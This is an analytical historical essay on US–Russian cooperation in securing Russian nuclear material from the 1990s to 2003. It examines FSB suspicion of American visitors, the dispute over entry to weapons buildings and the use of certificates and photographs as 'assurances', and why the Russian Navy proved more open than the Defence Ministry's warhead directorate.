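The FSB also had to keep terrorists and thieves away from nuclear material. Its officers checked that alarms at nuclear sites were switched on and that guards were patrolling. If terrorists attacked a site, the head of the local FSB office took command. In 1992 and 1993 the FSB's predecessor recovered about 100 kilograms of natural uranium stolen from a fuel plant at Glazov. The service therefore had good reason to want the fences and sensors that Americans were offering.

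The FSB's special forces also tested the sites. Bukharin retells a journalist's account of an exercise in which a unit called Vympel looked for a way into Sarov while the local FSB and police tried to catch its scouts. The scouts opened a small business that took children to see places of worship, set up a base in a nearby women's monastery, and worked out that divers could enter the city along the Satis River. In later stages, the unit had to get past the perimeter sensors and patrols and then secretly enter Avangard. Officers who knew about this exercise had practical reasons to doubt visitors with harmless job titles.

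Bukharin proposed that the Energy Department deal directly with the FSB and make use of its interest in preventing theft. American officials had mostly treated the FSB as an outside obstacle, and there had been few contacts on nuclear matters since the 1994 visit to its headquarters. He suggested that the two agencies sign a memorandum of cooperation and begin by working on how to protect nuclear material and power plants. They could compare unclassified methods for testing a site's defences and discuss what kind of attacker a site should be able to stop.

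The FSB had dealt with American agencies outside the nuclear programmes. It had a direct channel to the CIA and FBI offices in Moscow, and in 1999 it signed a memorandum with the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Before September 2001, it had also called for cooperation against terrorism but received little response.

Bukharin also describes serious obstacles. Relations between the CIA and Russia's foreign intelligence service suffered badly in 1994, when the United States arrested Aldrich Ames, a Russian spy inside the CIA. American agencies withheld details about Russian institutes they suspected of helping Iran's missile programme, because they feared the FSB would warn the institutes. In 2002 a Moscow court convicted an FSB lieutenant colonel of stealing more than 10,000 secret documents and selling them to Russian companies. Bukharin expected the FSB to remain suspicious even if the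 cooperation went well. Although his plan could have given the FSB a stake in the security work, it could not have shown that any particular visitor was harmless.

### What the visitors reported home

American visitors did tell their government what they saw, and the programmes could not have worked without those reports. In his chapter for Bidgood and Potter, Bunn writes that the most compelling information about poor security came from Americans who had been inside Russian sites. Kenneth Fairfax, the science officer at the US embassy in Moscow, sent Washington alarming cables about the sites. He was the first American allowed into the plutonium works under a granite mountain at Krasnoyarsk-26, and he later oversaw the cooperation from the National Security Council. An American intelligence committee concluded in a classified study that no nuclear facility in the former Soviet Union had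 adequate security. Bunn does not identify the committee's sources, but they probably included visitors' reports.

The laboratories also questioned staff who returned from abroad. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2000), an audit of foreign travel by employees of Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge, found that they made about 1,500 trips a year to countries that the department considered a security risk. Russia was among the most visited. All four laboratories debriefed returning travellers, in person or with a questionnaire. The stated purpose was defensive, to find out whether a foreign intelligence service had approached them. Livermore banned one employee from returning to a country after he withheld information in a debriefing.

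Travellers also had to write a trip report, often highly technical, that listed the people they had met and described important discussions. The Energy Department used these reports partly to identify and monitor scientific work abroad. This is information gathering, but many governments and companies expect something similar from employees who travel. GAO was checking how well the laboratories protected American secrets and did not examine whether intelligence agencies used the reports to learn Russian ones.

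In the week before one trip to Sarov, Toevs also went to Los Alamos's intelligence facilities to look at satellite photographs of the Avangard plant. During the visit, Lev Ryabev of Minatom showed him on a map which buildings the Americans could help to convert. Ryabev mentioned a road to the back gate and added, "as you know from looking at your satellite photos", which made Toevs smile. Ryabev evidently assumed that American visitors would see such pictures, but he went on with the project.

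In March 1999 Toevs collected information for another part of the American government, this time with Russian consent. The weapons institute at Sarov had bought 16 IBM computers and used them to design weapons, in breach of American export law. Congress threatened to end the joint programmes, so the institute agreed to move the computers to a civilian computing centre. Over breakfast, an enforcement official from the US Commerce Department had Toevs and a colleague from Livermore raise their right hands, and half jokingly made them export agents. They then checked the serial numbers and wrote a report for Congress. The inspection was open and agreed in advance, but it shows that a laboratory scientist could take on an official's task in the middle of a visit.

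Zelenkin's main accusation, that American intelligence officers held laboratory jobs as cover, goes well beyond any of this, and Bukharin reports no confirmed case. The public evidence does not establish whether the CIA received the debriefings or gave travellers questions to ask. At least one agency probably took an interest, since Hecker had recommended the visits in 1990 as a source of intelligence, but reading scientists' trip reports is different from placing undercover officers in the laboratories.

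American counterintelligence officers could be just as suspicious. They counted more than 75 attempts at espionage against travellers from the four laboratories between 1995 and 1999. GAO could not publish the countries involved, so the number of Russian cases is not public. Some cases are hard to explain innocently. In one country, an official opened a wall panel during a meeting and changed the tapes in a bank of video cameras. But the list also includes a traveller whose host gave him postcards of a city he had mentioned only to his interpreter. The officers took this as a sign that the interpreter was reporting on him, though the host may only have wanted to give him a present. The officers also believed that they knew of only a small part of the cases, which is the kind of worst-case assumption that Bukharin found in the FSB.

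### Other reasons for refusing entry

Russian officials sometimes had something to hide that was not a military secret, and the clearest examples come from biology. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons but secretly kept a weapons programme that employed 60,000 people at more than 50 sites. President Yeltsin admitted this in 1992, but Russia never disclosed all the locations. The Defense Department later offered to improve security at laboratories that held dangerous germs. GAO's 2003 audit found that the Health Ministry kept its five anti-plague institutes and their field stations completely closed to this effort. According to Defense Department officials, the ministry feared that accepting help would amount to admitting that the institutes had worked on weapons. A visitor with no link to intelligence could have exposed that past by reporting what he saw, so a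 promise not to spy would have done little to reassure the ministry.

This explanation comes from American officials, and it is incomplete. Vector and Obolensk, the two largest former biological weapons centres, did accept new fences and alarms. Nine Russian ministries and other bodies shared control of the biological sites, and none of them could sign for all. In 1999 the Russian government rejected a draft agreement between the Defense Department and the Health Ministry because it thought the ministry should not make an exclusive deal with the American military. It also rejected a version that would have paired the ministry with the US health department, which suggests that the American military's involvement was not the only problem. By the end of 2002 the Defense Department had installed security equipment at only two of the 49 biological sites where the two countries had joint projects.

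Managers at Sarov worried about the IBM computers. Vladimir Rogachev, who handled the institute's foreign relations, told Toevs that he trusted him and Hecker but was nervous about letting in the Commerce Department. He feared its officials might find something wrong and close all the joint programmes. Toevs replied that he and Hecker had already raised this with the officials, who had promised to help correct any problems. The visit went ahead, and the institute's director let Toevs inspect the computers before Moscow had given final permission. A deputy head of security, who had gone to Moscow to get it, asked Toevs to keep this quiet to protect the director. At least some security staff in Sarov were therefore willing to take risks for Americans they knew. A protocol officer there told Toevs that the head of security approved his lists of 10 or 12 people to meet, while other Americans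 had names struck off much shorter lists.

Pride also played a part. Bunn writes in Bidgood and Potter's volume that many Russians resented the cooperation because it presented their country as too weak to look after its own nuclear stockpile. The Americans paid for most of the work and so had more say in it, which Russian participants sometimes thought unfair.

American funding could make Russian officials more willing to admit visitors. Rogachev once asked Toevs to spread a year's budget thinly over a long list of projects, because his colleagues were not allowed to work with the Americans on any project without American funding. In later years, when the large jobs were finished and only small sums remained, Russian officials were less willing to admit visitors and called such trips "nuclear tourism". The buildings were presumably no more secret than before, which suggests that fear of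 espionage was not the only reason for refusing.

Bunn adds that a middle-ranking security official at Minatom risked his career by letting Americans in, but could always blame them for a delay. He might have found it safer to refuse the visitors even if he believed they were all honest engineers.

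## The dispute over entry to nuclear weapons buildings, 1997 to 2003

In autumn 1995 the American and Russian nuclear laboratories agreed on a way to secure buildings that no American could enter. Russian staff would install the equipment, and the Americans would accept photographs, certificates and similar evidence instead of visiting. In the winter of 1997–98 the two governments extended the idea, on paper, to the four plants where Russia assembled its warheads. In September 1999 the US Energy Department stopped signing new contracts at those plants and at both weapons design institutes because its staff could not get in. In January 2003 Americans still could not enter about three quarters of the buildings in the nuclear weapons complex, which held most of Russia's weapons-usable material.

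### How assurances worked

Both sides referred to these substitutes for entry as "assurances". According to Talmadge, Russian officials certified in writing the work their staff had done, a Russian technical institute reported on it, and the site sent photographs and videotape of the equipment in use. The two teams could agree on extra measures for a particular building. Because no foreigner went inside, the site's manager did not break the secrecy law, and the FSB had no visitor to watch.

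The laboratories agreed on the general idea quickly. Applying it to buildings at Sarov and Snezhinsk, the two design centres, took far more effort, because an American who accepted a certificate had to trust the Russian who had signed it. The team leaders eventually agreed on measures for some of the most sensitive buildings at both sites, and the upgrades began.

The four assembly plants, Avangard (also in Sarov) and those in the closed cities of Lesnoy, Trekhgorny and Zarechny, were harder still. According to Talmadge, each held thousands of kilograms of both plutonium and highly enriched uranium. In the winter of 1997–98 the Energy Department and Minatom committed in writing to using assurances at all four. Five years later, GAO found that work had not begun at any of them.

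The two sides may have understood the arrangement differently from the start. GAO reported in March 2000 that American teams had signed contracts for buildings they could not enter, partly because they hoped to build trust and gain entry later. The Russian scientists saw assurances as a lasting way to deal with a law they had no power to change. An American manager who had expected assurances to lead to visits would have concluded by 1999 that the Russians were not keeping their side of the bargain.

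### New rules and new people

The written commitment on the assembly plants came just as officials at the Energy Department's headquarters were taking control of the programme from the laboratories. In 1998 they issued guidelines instructing teams at every Russian site to protect the most dangerous material first and at close range. Teams could do neither without knowing what material a building held and where it was. A project that relied on assurances was therefore likely to fall short of the guidelines even if the Russian workers did good work.

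The department also set up a Technical Survey Team of eight laboratory specialists to judge each project against the guidelines. The team estimated the risk of theft before the work began and how much the new equipment would reduce it. From January 1999 to September 2000 they reviewed projects at 30 of the 40 Russian sites. GAO reports that they found a reduced risk at 22 sites and little or no reduction at six, and thought it too early to judge the other two.

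According to Talmadge, the Survey Team rejected assurances and insisted on full physical access. The programme's managers argued that reviewers could not properly review work in buildings Americans could not enter. Yet the reviewers did not generally travel to the Russian sites. GAO's 2001 audit describes them reading project documents and questioning the American team that had done the work. In practice, they would accept an American colleague's description of a vault but not a Russian director's certificate. This made some sense, because the director's institute was being paid for the work. But the American team also wanted a good review, and it could be wrong about what it had seen.

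Talmadge found that the managers wrote the guidelines without consulting anyone in Russia and applied them to projects already under way. They froze some projects and cancelled others. Russian scientists who had spent months persuading their ministry to accept a project then had to tell it that the Americans had changed their minds.

The people involved also changed, as headquarters sent officials on every trip and many of the American scientists who knew the Russian teams left the programme. Hecker said that within about two years the laboratories went from being "the brains of the program" to being its hands. Jack Caravelli, who ran the programme from 1999 to 2002, told Talmadge that the department did it because it served American interests, "not because we like the Russians". Assurances had depended on trust between two team leaders, and they became harder to use once one of those leaders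 had left.

Similar changes took place in Moscow. Viktor Mikhailov, the minister who had protected the early work, resigned in 1998 amid accusations of corruption. Former FSB officers took senior posts at Minatom, some in the offices that oversaw the American programme. Russian scientists had once brought the FSB into their plans early, but now the ministries negotiated and didn't involve the FSB until later. Even Americans who had visited many times had to wait six weeks for a visa.

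### The suspension of September 1999

In 1999 the Energy Department's inspector general, its internal auditor, examined the programme. The main criticism, quoted by Talmadge, was that the lack of entry "reduced assurances" that upgrades were justified, properly installed and used. The audit also listed other ways to judge the work. Reviewers could study drawings, compare a Russian building with a similar American one, or collect operating data from the equipment. But the managers, who had worried for years that one bad audit could end the programme, paid most attention to the criticism.

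The department then told Russia that it would sign no more contracts at six sites unless Americans got better access. The sites were the design institutes at Sarov and Snezhinsk and the four assembly plants. Work under existing contracts continued. Talmadge dates this ultimatum to a few months after the audit, but the audit came out in September 1999, and GAO dates the suspension to the same month. Perhaps the managers had seen a draft of the audit or had already decided to suspend new contracts.

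The Americans had reason to be uneasy about what they were paying for, because Minatom had given them only rough estimates of how many buildings at the six sites contained nuclear material. They did not know how many of those buildings needed security systems or what kind of material was inside. GAO reported that the American team at Sarov could not identify which buildings had received US-funded equipment.

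In October 1999, a month after the suspension, the two governments signed a new agreement, negotiated over the summer, on the whole programme. It allowed assurances as a way to check work at sites where Russian law kept Americans out. Elsewhere, the Americans had a right to visit the places where work was being done to check its quality. To address some of the worry about spying, it also required each government to minimise the number of people who saw information marked sensitive, and to use what it received only for the agreement's purposes.

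The Energy Department kept its suspension anyway. In *Renewing the Partnership*, Bukharin, Bunn and Luongo (2000) objected that the United States had cut off new work after signing agreements on how to do it without entering the buildings. They called their chapter on the dispute "A Case Study of How Not to Maintain a Partnership". Talmadge adds that the decision seemed to confirm what some in the Russian security services had always suspected, that the scientific cooperation was an excuse for gathering intelligence.

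Her account of these months relies heavily on *Renewing the Partnership* and on people from the laboratories, which had lost control of the programme. The two works should therefore be treated as roughly one source with a stake in the dispute. GAO got most of its information from the Energy Department, which had its own reasons to blame the Russians for slow progress. But the two sets of sources agree on the main events and differ mostly over whether the suspension was sensible.

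In January 2000 the department partly backed down. Under its new guidance, entry was still the preferred method, but headquarters could approve an alternative if a site refused. The alternatives included photographs and videotapes taken before and after the work, an inspection by a single member of the American team, and certificates signed by the site's director. The contract would specify which of these the site had to supply, and the department would pay only after receiving them. Teams also had to ask what category of material each building held.

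This was close to what the laboratories had agreed in 1995, but with tighter control over payment. It came too late to restart much work. Thirteen months later the department was trying out the approach with Sarov and Snezhinsk but had not reached an agreement with either.

### The list of visitors

In early 2000, American officials also offered to form a group of about 30 experts, who would be the only Americans allowed into the sensitive parts of Russia's weapons complex. No more than five would go on any one visit. The officials copied the idea from their work with the Russian Navy, which had dealt with the same four Americans throughout and had let them into its fuel stores. They also offered to hold a workshop at an American nuclear site to show Russian officials exactly what kind of access the United States wanted.

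With a fixed list, Russia's security officers could investigate 30 people thoroughly instead of starting again with each delegation, and they would notice if anyone on the list began asking odd questions. The Americans would benefit too, because the same people would return often enough to know a site well.

The two governments signed an access agreement in September 2001. It set out which Energy Department staff could visit, how many times and for how long. In April 2002 the department said the agreement would allow it to start work at several closed buildings. But the agreement did not oblige Russia to open any particular building. Officials from both countries told GAO that the agreement had done little to improve access to new buildings and in some cases had reduced access.

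In July 2002, GAO's auditors asked to see the Mayak plutonium works and a civilian fuel plant at Novosibirsk. Minatom refused because the auditors' names were not on the list, and they had to meet the managers of both plants elsewhere. Secrecy can hardly explain the refusal at Novosibirsk, because Minatom had already given American engineers enough access to replace nine run-down storage buildings there with a single new one.

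GAO's audits give counts of the buildings as they stood in February 2001 and January 2003.

| Type of building | No American entry, 2001 | No American entry, 2003 | Work finished, 2001 | Work finished, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons complex | 93 of 127 (73%) | 98 of 133 (74%) | 9 of 127 | 14 of 133 |
| Civilian sites | 11 of 89 (12%) | No figure | 51 of 89 | 85 of 110, including naval fuel |
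| Naval fuel sites | 0 of 36 | No figure | 21 of 36 | Counted with civilian sites |

The totals differ because the department revised its list of buildings between the two counts. Americans could enter 34 buildings in the weapons complex in 2001, and could enter or expected to enter 35 in 2003. Three years of pressure, a new government agreement and a list of approved visitors had produced very little additional access. Russian officials in the complex told GAO they were very unlikely ever to let Americans into the most sensitive areas.

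Meanwhile, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress added $150 million to the $163 million it had already approved for the year, and the department brought forward its target for securing all the material from 2010 to 2008. But the department could not spend much of the money on its priority, securing buildings. The programme had spent 72 percent of its money on this from 1993 to 2000, but only 43 percent in 2001 and 2002, when most of the rest went to work such as transport security, guard equipment and the upkeep of older systems.

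The department told GAO that its progress had not slowed and pointed to the growing number of contracts it was signing with Minatom. GAO replied that many of the contracts were small and that some had nothing to do with securing buildings. It advised the department to reconsider the 2008 target.

### The case for insisting on entry

The Americans had made mistakes that seeing inside the buildings might have prevented. In the best-known case, at Tomsk-7, a team put new equipment around material that posed little danger. At Snezhinsk, the department spent about $1 million on a full set of upgrades for a building that no American had ever entered, and it could not confirm that the equipment was there. An official told GAO that the department would not have approved the work under its later rules.

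Sarov is a more worrying example because it had tried the alternative for several years, with the American team handing over equipment and Sarov's own staff installing it in buildings the Americans could not enter. The Survey Team concluded that security had improved a little but that the risk of theft remained high.

Far more money was at stake than the Snezhinsk case suggests. In 2001 the department expected to spend another $823 million on installing systems, and 171 of its 252 buildings were unfinished. That comes to nearly $5 million per unfinished building, or about $450 million for the 93 weapons buildings that Americans could not enter. The estimate is rough because the buildings varied greatly in size. Still, a manager who had to defend the budget before Congress would not want to spend that much based only on photographs.

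Work was also slow where Americans had to leave it to the Russians. GAO found that installers at one site in the weapons complex were not being paid, and that those at another worked on the security systems only in their spare time. A Russian contractor took 22 months to produce an incomplete design for one building. By February 2000, before the suspension could have had much effect, the department had finished work at only 11 of the 171 buildings it then counted in the complex.

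### The case for accepting assurances

Still, the suspension left much of the most dangerous material without the programme's protection. By January 2003 the programme had helped to protect 228 of Russia's roughly 600 tonnes of weapons-usable material. Most of the remainder was in the weapons complex, where a single building could hold several tonnes, and much of it was in the department's highest category of danger. Badly fitted alarms might have wasted money, but delay risked a theft, and a few kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb.

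When the department withheld contracts, it also put pressure on the wrong people. The institutes lost money and equipment, and the scientists who had argued for cooperation lost credibility, but the officials who could have granted access lost nothing. A security officer at Minatom was safer if no Americans came at all. A threat to stop the work was unlikely to change his mind, and the figures for 2001 and 2003 suggest that it did not.

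Some of the problems that the department blamed on lack of access also occurred at sites Americans could visit. At two civilian institutes, in Gatchina and Moscow, teams had installed equipment around the edge of the site instead of close to the material. GAO's auditors saw guards ignoring alarms and a gate standing open at sites that had let them in. GAO reports that the team at Tomsk-7 "did not verify" what it was protecting, but does not say whether the Russians had prevented it from doing so.

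Whether assurances were good enough depends on what the Americans needed to know. Photographs taken before and after a job can show fairly well that a door or camera is in place. They show much less about what is in the containers, but Russia could have told the Americans the category of material without letting anyone in. Whether staff still use the equipment a year later is the hardest thing to check from outside, but records from the radiation detectors at the gates could partly show this. The department already paid for these records at some sites, and they could show how often a detector had been running and whether it had broken down or been switched off. Bukharin, Bunn and Luongo also recommended realistic tests with Russian teams playing the thieves, which would have revealed lazy guards better than an announced American visit.

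Talmadge goes further, arguing that the laboratories' approach could have continued to work. She rejects the common explanation for the slowdown, that the two countries had done the easy jobs first and had only hard ones left, because the laboratories had begun with Sarov, one of the most secret places in Russia. Her point holds for Sarov but less well for the programme as a whole. GAO reported that the department had concentrated at first on civilian research institutes, partly because they were more willing to let Americans in. The assembly plants had always been harder, and the written promise of 1997–98 led to no work there in the year and a half or more before the suspension.

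Her argument is stronger on the narrower question of whether Russia would still have accepted assurances in 1999. By that October, Mikhailov had gone, Vladimir Putin had gone from heading the FSB to being prime minister, and the security services were becoming stricter. Russia nevertheless signed an agreement that allowed work without entry. The Energy Department could have tested that offer at one or two buildings for a few million dollars. Instead it waited for access that Russian law forbade and Minatom's officials had little reason to grant.

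### Ways around the closed door

The department eventually tried assurances again, at Snezhinsk. American staff could enter most of one building and used video and photographs to assess the vulnerability of the rest. This was a bigger concession than accepting a photograph of a finished alarm, because the Americans were now planning the system from pictures. By January 2003 they had not used the method in any other building.

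The January 2000 guidance also allowed the Americans to send in a single inspector. One visitor is easy to escort and can report only what he or she remembers. That would have suited the Russians, but the Americans would have needed someone who understood locks, alarms and nuclear accounting equally well. GAO's audits do not describe any building where the two sides tried this.

Under a more ambitious plan, the department offered to build or convert one central store at a site, and the Russians would move plutonium and uranium into it from many older buildings. American engineers could help design a new building because it had never held secrets, and they would not have to see the workshops and vaults it replaced. The site would also have fewer buildings to guard. Novosibirsk had already consolidated material from its nine old buildings in this way. In the weapons complex, the two sides had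 agreed in principle on at least one such store by 2003, but they had not signed a final agreement or begun construction.

At the Avangard warhead assembly plant in Sarov, the Russians drew a new boundary between secret and civilian space. In 1999 and 2000, the Nuclear Cities Initiative converted about 500,000 square feet of buildings on the side of the plant farthest from the town to civilian use. Fences and security equipment separated the new business park from the remaining warhead work, so foreigners could visit the civilian side without entering the secret one. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson toured the civilian side in October 1999, weeks after his department had suspended new security contracts at the plant.

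The new fence worked because Russia had already decided to give up those buildings, and a fence could not have worked for a vault in daily use. It brought no American closer to Avangard's plutonium, but it allowed the United States to pay for security at an assembly plant while entry was still in dispute under the material protection programme. This was perhaps possible because the Americans did not need to inspect what lay on the other side.

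In July 2003 the two countries reached another agreement of this limited kind. The U.S. Department of Energy (2003) announced that Americans could enter Seversk and Zheleznogorsk, the closed cities formerly called Tomsk-7 and Krasnoyarsk-26, to begin shutting down Russia's last reactors for making weapons-grade plutonium. Although the material protection programme had been working in both cities since the mid-1990s, the reactor programme had to negotiate its own access.

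## Warhead and fuel sites: the Navy compared with the Defence Ministry

While Minatom kept Americans out of most of its weapons buildings, the Russian Navy let them into every building where it stored reactor fuel. By January 2003, the US Energy Department had also improved security at 33 of the Navy's 36 warhead sites. The 12th Main Directorate, the branch of the Ministry of Defence that stores and maintains Russia's warheads, would not say where its storage sites were. It received 123 kilometres of American fencing, installed about a third of it, and did not let Americans check the work.

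The Russian Navy and the Defence Ministry were both military bodies working under the same secrecy law, and both were discussing American help by 1995. The contrast between them is therefore a way to test explanations of why Russian officials let Americans in or kept them out.

### How the Navy came to ask

In March 1995 the Navy contacted security specialists at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, where American engineers had recently finished most of their work on Building 116. The institute designed the Navy's reactors and trained its nuclear staff. Accounts differ on whether the Navy wanted Americans from the start. Talmadge writes that the Navy asked the institute to act as a go-between with the United States. *United States-Russian laboratory-to-laboratory cooperation on protection, control, and accounting*, a paper by participants, says that the Navy simply proposed the work to the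 institute, and that the idea of American help came up because the institute's own project had gone well. In both accounts, the institute could vouch for the Americans to the Navy, its longtime partner.

The two governments negotiated for more than a year before the Energy Department, the institute and the Navy issued a joint statement in July 1996. Without waiting for the statement, the scientists signed a protocol in February calling for "one small, coherent and experienced U.S. team" to handle every project. An Energy Department official told Talmadge that they had started "virtually without top-level permission". In May they began work at the Severomorsk naval base, which had Russia's largest store of fresh naval fuel.

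The fuel was highly enriched uranium, at between 20 and 90 percent. According to *United States - Russian Cooperation on Protection, Control, and Accounting for Naval Nuclear Materials*, by Sukhoruchkin, Grigoriev and colleagues, the factory made the uranium into fuel assemblies and sent them by rail to the Northern and Pacific Fleets. The fleets stored them on land or aboard service ships until a reactor needed refuelling. The Americans helped to protect the ships too. In September 1999, the month the Energy Department stopped signing contracts at six weapons sites, Nilsen (1999) reported a new security system on the service ship PM-63, which could carry about 480 fresh assemblies.

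### One small team

The American team had four members, each from a different laboratory. Other Americans must have helped, because the paper by Sukhoruchkin and colleagues has ten American authors. The four probably did most of the talking to the Navy and called on colleagues when needed.

The two sides visited each other's sites, then worked on one facility at a time, agreeing on the plans, designs and purchases together. Instead of holding strict formal inspections, American and Russian specialists assessed each site together before and after the upgrade. Maerli (2003), in *U.S.-Russian Naval Security Upgrades*, credits the programme's success largely to this flexible, step-by-step approach and the trust that grew out of it. In another article, quoted by Talmadge, he concedes that the Americans may have lost some insight by giving up formal inspections, but thinks the information their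 Russian colleagues volunteered probably made up for it.

The Navy would work only with this team and with the same manager at the Energy Department. The department tried more than once to change the arrangement, and the Russians refused each time. A small fixed team suited Russian security officers for the same reasons as the later list of 30 approved visitors, but the Navy chose this arrangement itself and insisted on it from the beginning.

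The team also had protectors in both countries. Whenever the department's headquarters threatened to move the naval work away from one of the American laboratories, the staff of a powerful senator from that laboratory's state defended it. In Moscow, Admiral Nikolai Yurasov, who headed the Defence Ministry's inspectorate for nuclear safety and security, dealt with military opponents of the work and reduced tensions with the FSB. NNSA's *Security Upgrades Completed in Russian Northern Fleet* (2003), a press release from the Energy Department agency that ran the programme by then, reports that the Americans were still working with the Kurchatov Institute and the Navy when they finished two sites near Murmansk in December 2003.

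### From fuel to warheads

In 1998 the Navy asked the Energy Department to help protect its warheads as well, and the work began the next year. The 36 sites were five storage sites, four rail transfer points where crews moved warheads between trains and trucks, and 27 operational sites, such as the piers where crews loaded missiles onto submarines.

Rapid upgrades cost about $1 million a site and required little study of what was already there. Workers repaired fences, replaced guard towers and put vehicle barriers at the gates. Comprehensive upgrades, which also guarded against insiders, cost about $10 million a site and began with a vulnerability assessment. GAO found that by January 2003 all 33 upgraded sites had the rapid measures, but only eight had the full set, and workers had yet to finish installing it at five more. New American rules then barred most further aid to operational sites.

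Navy cooperation was less complete for warheads than for fuel. The Energy Department had visited some of the 33 sites as many as four times but had never seen nine of them. The Ministry of Defence restricted access to some of those nine. Department officials said they had not reached the others because they could make only a limited number of trips a year, and that they planned to visit them all eventually.

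So the department helped to secure naval sites it had not seen, in the same years that it refused new contracts at the warhead assembly plants because it could not enter them. Perhaps it had less need to inspect a fence than a system of sensors and inventories around tonnes of plutonium. Even so, American flexibility contributed to the naval results, as did Russian openness.

The Americans also asked for less access. Officials from the Energy and Defense Departments told GAO they did not need to enter the bunkers where Russia kept its warheads, because they were doing very little work inside them. They wanted to see the perimeter, the entrance and the guards' buildings, where most of the equipment would go.

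### The directorate's fences

The US Defense Department made the same modest request of the Russian Ministry of Defence's 12th Main Directorate and made almost no progress for eight years. It had signed an agreement on warhead security with the ministry in 1995. The directorate ran the large national warhead stores and shared control of smaller ones at naval, air and missile bases. It kept their number and locations secret and told the Americans only that it needed 123 kilometres of perimeter fencing for 52 sites. The Defense Department planned its whole programme around these two figures.

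The fence had three layers, with sensors to detect intruders. The Americans began delivering it in late 1997, and the ministry agreed to put it up at its own expense. In spring 2002 the ministry reported that it had installed 42 kilometres and was more than two years behind schedule. It did not say where the new fence stood or when it would finish.

The US Defense Department believed that the Russian Defence Ministry could not afford experienced contractors. The Department estimated that installation would cost about $1 million a kilometre, which comes to about $81 million for the remaining 81 kilometres. It refused to pay because it could not see the sites.

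Digges (2002), reporting for the environmental group Bellona, found that some of the equipment was still in its crates. The Pentagon told him that federal purchasing law prevented it from paying for work it could not inspect. A source in the FSB told him the shipments could be packed with spy equipment. Unlike the fear of visitors, this worry would not have been relieved by keeping Americans away from the sites.

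American officials had discussed accepting a Polaroid photograph of a Russian standing in front of a new fence with that day's newspaper, which would have shown that the fence existed without revealing where it was. The Energy Department had allowed photographs as evidence since January 2000 and had improved nine naval sites without seeing them, so American rules seem to have allowed the Pentagon more flexibility than it used. Photographs might have released money for the fences, but they could not have helped with comprehensive upgrades, which engineers had to design for each site.

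The directorate was just as reluctant to share information about its rail transfer points, where Defense Department officials thought warheads were most vulnerable. The department had no plan to protect these sites because it knew so little about them. The Russian Navy, by contrast, had accepted American upgrades at all four of its transfer points.

### The training centre and the 2003 agreement

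To make some progress without entering the stores, the Defense Department set up the Security Assessment and Training Center near Moscow. It spent $35 million there testing the comprehensive upgrades it hoped to install, and it helped the directorate train its guards there. Engineers could check whether a sensor or an alarm display worked, and Russian officers presumably had a chance to look inside equipment that the FSB suspected.

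Work at the centre could not replace a survey of a real store. A sensor position that works on a test fence may be wrong for another site, where the ground, the roads and the distance to the guardhouse are different. By January 2003 the directorate had shown the Americans two sites so they could demonstrate how they would assess a store and install the equipment. The Americans had not finished comprehensive upgrades at any of the stores in their plans.

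In 2002 the United States missed an opportunity. The law required the administration to certify each year that Russia was meeting its arms control commitments before Nunn-Lugar money could be spent freely. Early that year the administration declined because of doubts about Russia's chemical and biological weapons, and the Defense Department could not sign new warhead security contracts for eight months. Kenneth Luongo, who co-wrote *Renewing the Partnership*, told Digges that Russia had just quietly invited American officials to inspect eight sensitive sites, after years of American requests. He said of the administration, "These guys pull the plug to make an ideological point," and feared that Russia would never repeat the offer.

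Luongo was too pessimistic. Russia had approved a law in spring 2002 that permitted visits, and in September the Defense Department signed an $83 million contract for comprehensive upgrades at eight storage sites, presumably the ones in the invitation. In February 2003 the department and the Ministry of Defence signed an agreement allowing American representatives limited visits to warhead sites where the ministry asked for help, so the ministry still chose the sites. Work was due to start that spring, but after so many delays GAO doubted that it would.

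| By early 2003 | Navy | 12th Main Directorate |
|---|---|---|
| American partner | Energy Department and its laboratories | Defense Department |
| Request for warhead sites | Upgrades at 36 sites | 123 km of fence for 52 undisclosed places |
| American visits to warhead sites | At least 24 | Two demonstration sites |
| Rapid upgrades | 33 sites | 42 km of fence, unchecked |
| Comprehensive upgrades | Eight finished, five under way | None |

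### Talmadge's explanation

Talmadge uses the naval programme as evidence for an argument about who should run this kind of cooperation. She thinks it works best when officials set the overall goals, win political support and money, coordinate the projects and provide a legal framework. Technical experts should then negotiate each project with their foreign counterparts, draw up the plans and supervise the work on site. The cooperation suffers if either group takes over too much of the other's job. She does not want scientists left to themselves, and she accepts that a growing programme needs more central coordination.

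In her view, the main programme came closest to this balance between 1995 and 1997. The Energy Department consulted a steering committee of senior laboratory experts, and a joint working group of American and Russian scientists met regularly to discuss progress and problems. Because laboratory staff handled the technical plans, officials had time to lobby Congress, and the budget nearly tripled in two years.

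Then ministries on both sides took control. In Washington, the officials who merged the two programmes stopped convening the steering committee and abolished most of the posts through which laboratory staff had influenced policy. The joint working group survived, but Talmadge writes that its American members were now rewarded for confronting the Russians. If a laboratory objected to a new rule, headquarters gave its work to another laboratory. In Moscow, the FSB and the Foreign Ministry gained influence over Minatom. The Foreign Ministry had been weak until Yevgeny Primakov, a former intelligence official, took charge of it in 1996.

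The changes in Washington and Moscow made each other worse, because the FSB distrusted American officials more than American scientists and now dealt mostly with officials.

The naval programme did not decline in this way over the same years. Talmadge argues that the original experts kept running it because the Navy and its American allies protected them, and because the programme was too small to attract much attention. By January 2001 the two sides had begun upgrades at every relevant fuel site, and Americans could enter all of the buildings there. At Minatom's weapons sites, Russia refused them entry to 73 percent of the buildings.

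She judges success by the number and importance of the sites that the programme reached. That is a good measure of Russian willingness to cooperate but a poor measure of security, because a team can gain access to many sites and still install bad alarms. She also admits that her explanation of the naval programme is somewhat speculative, because so little about it is public. Much of the praise for the programme comes from participants, including three Kurchatov Institute specialists, Antipov, Ponomarev-Stepnoi and Sukhoruchkin, in *The Kola Training and Technical Center of the Russian Navy*.

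Talmadge does not discuss the 12th Main Directorate. Her argument would predict trouble there, because the Defense Department negotiated with the ministry from the start and had no network of laboratory friendships. Several other explanations would predict it too.

### Other explanations

Talmadge includes a stronger FSB in her own account, so the disagreement is over whether American management mattered as well. The Navy's warhead work started in 1999, after the FSB had tightened its controls, and the FSB had officers in military units that handled warheads. A powerful and suspicious FSB was therefore not enough to keep Americans away from nuclear weapons sites. But the FSB might have cared less about a naval fence than about Sarov's design secrets, and Yurasov may have had more influence over it than anyone left at Minatom did. So the naval record does not prove that better American managers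 could have won the FSB's consent in the weapons complex.

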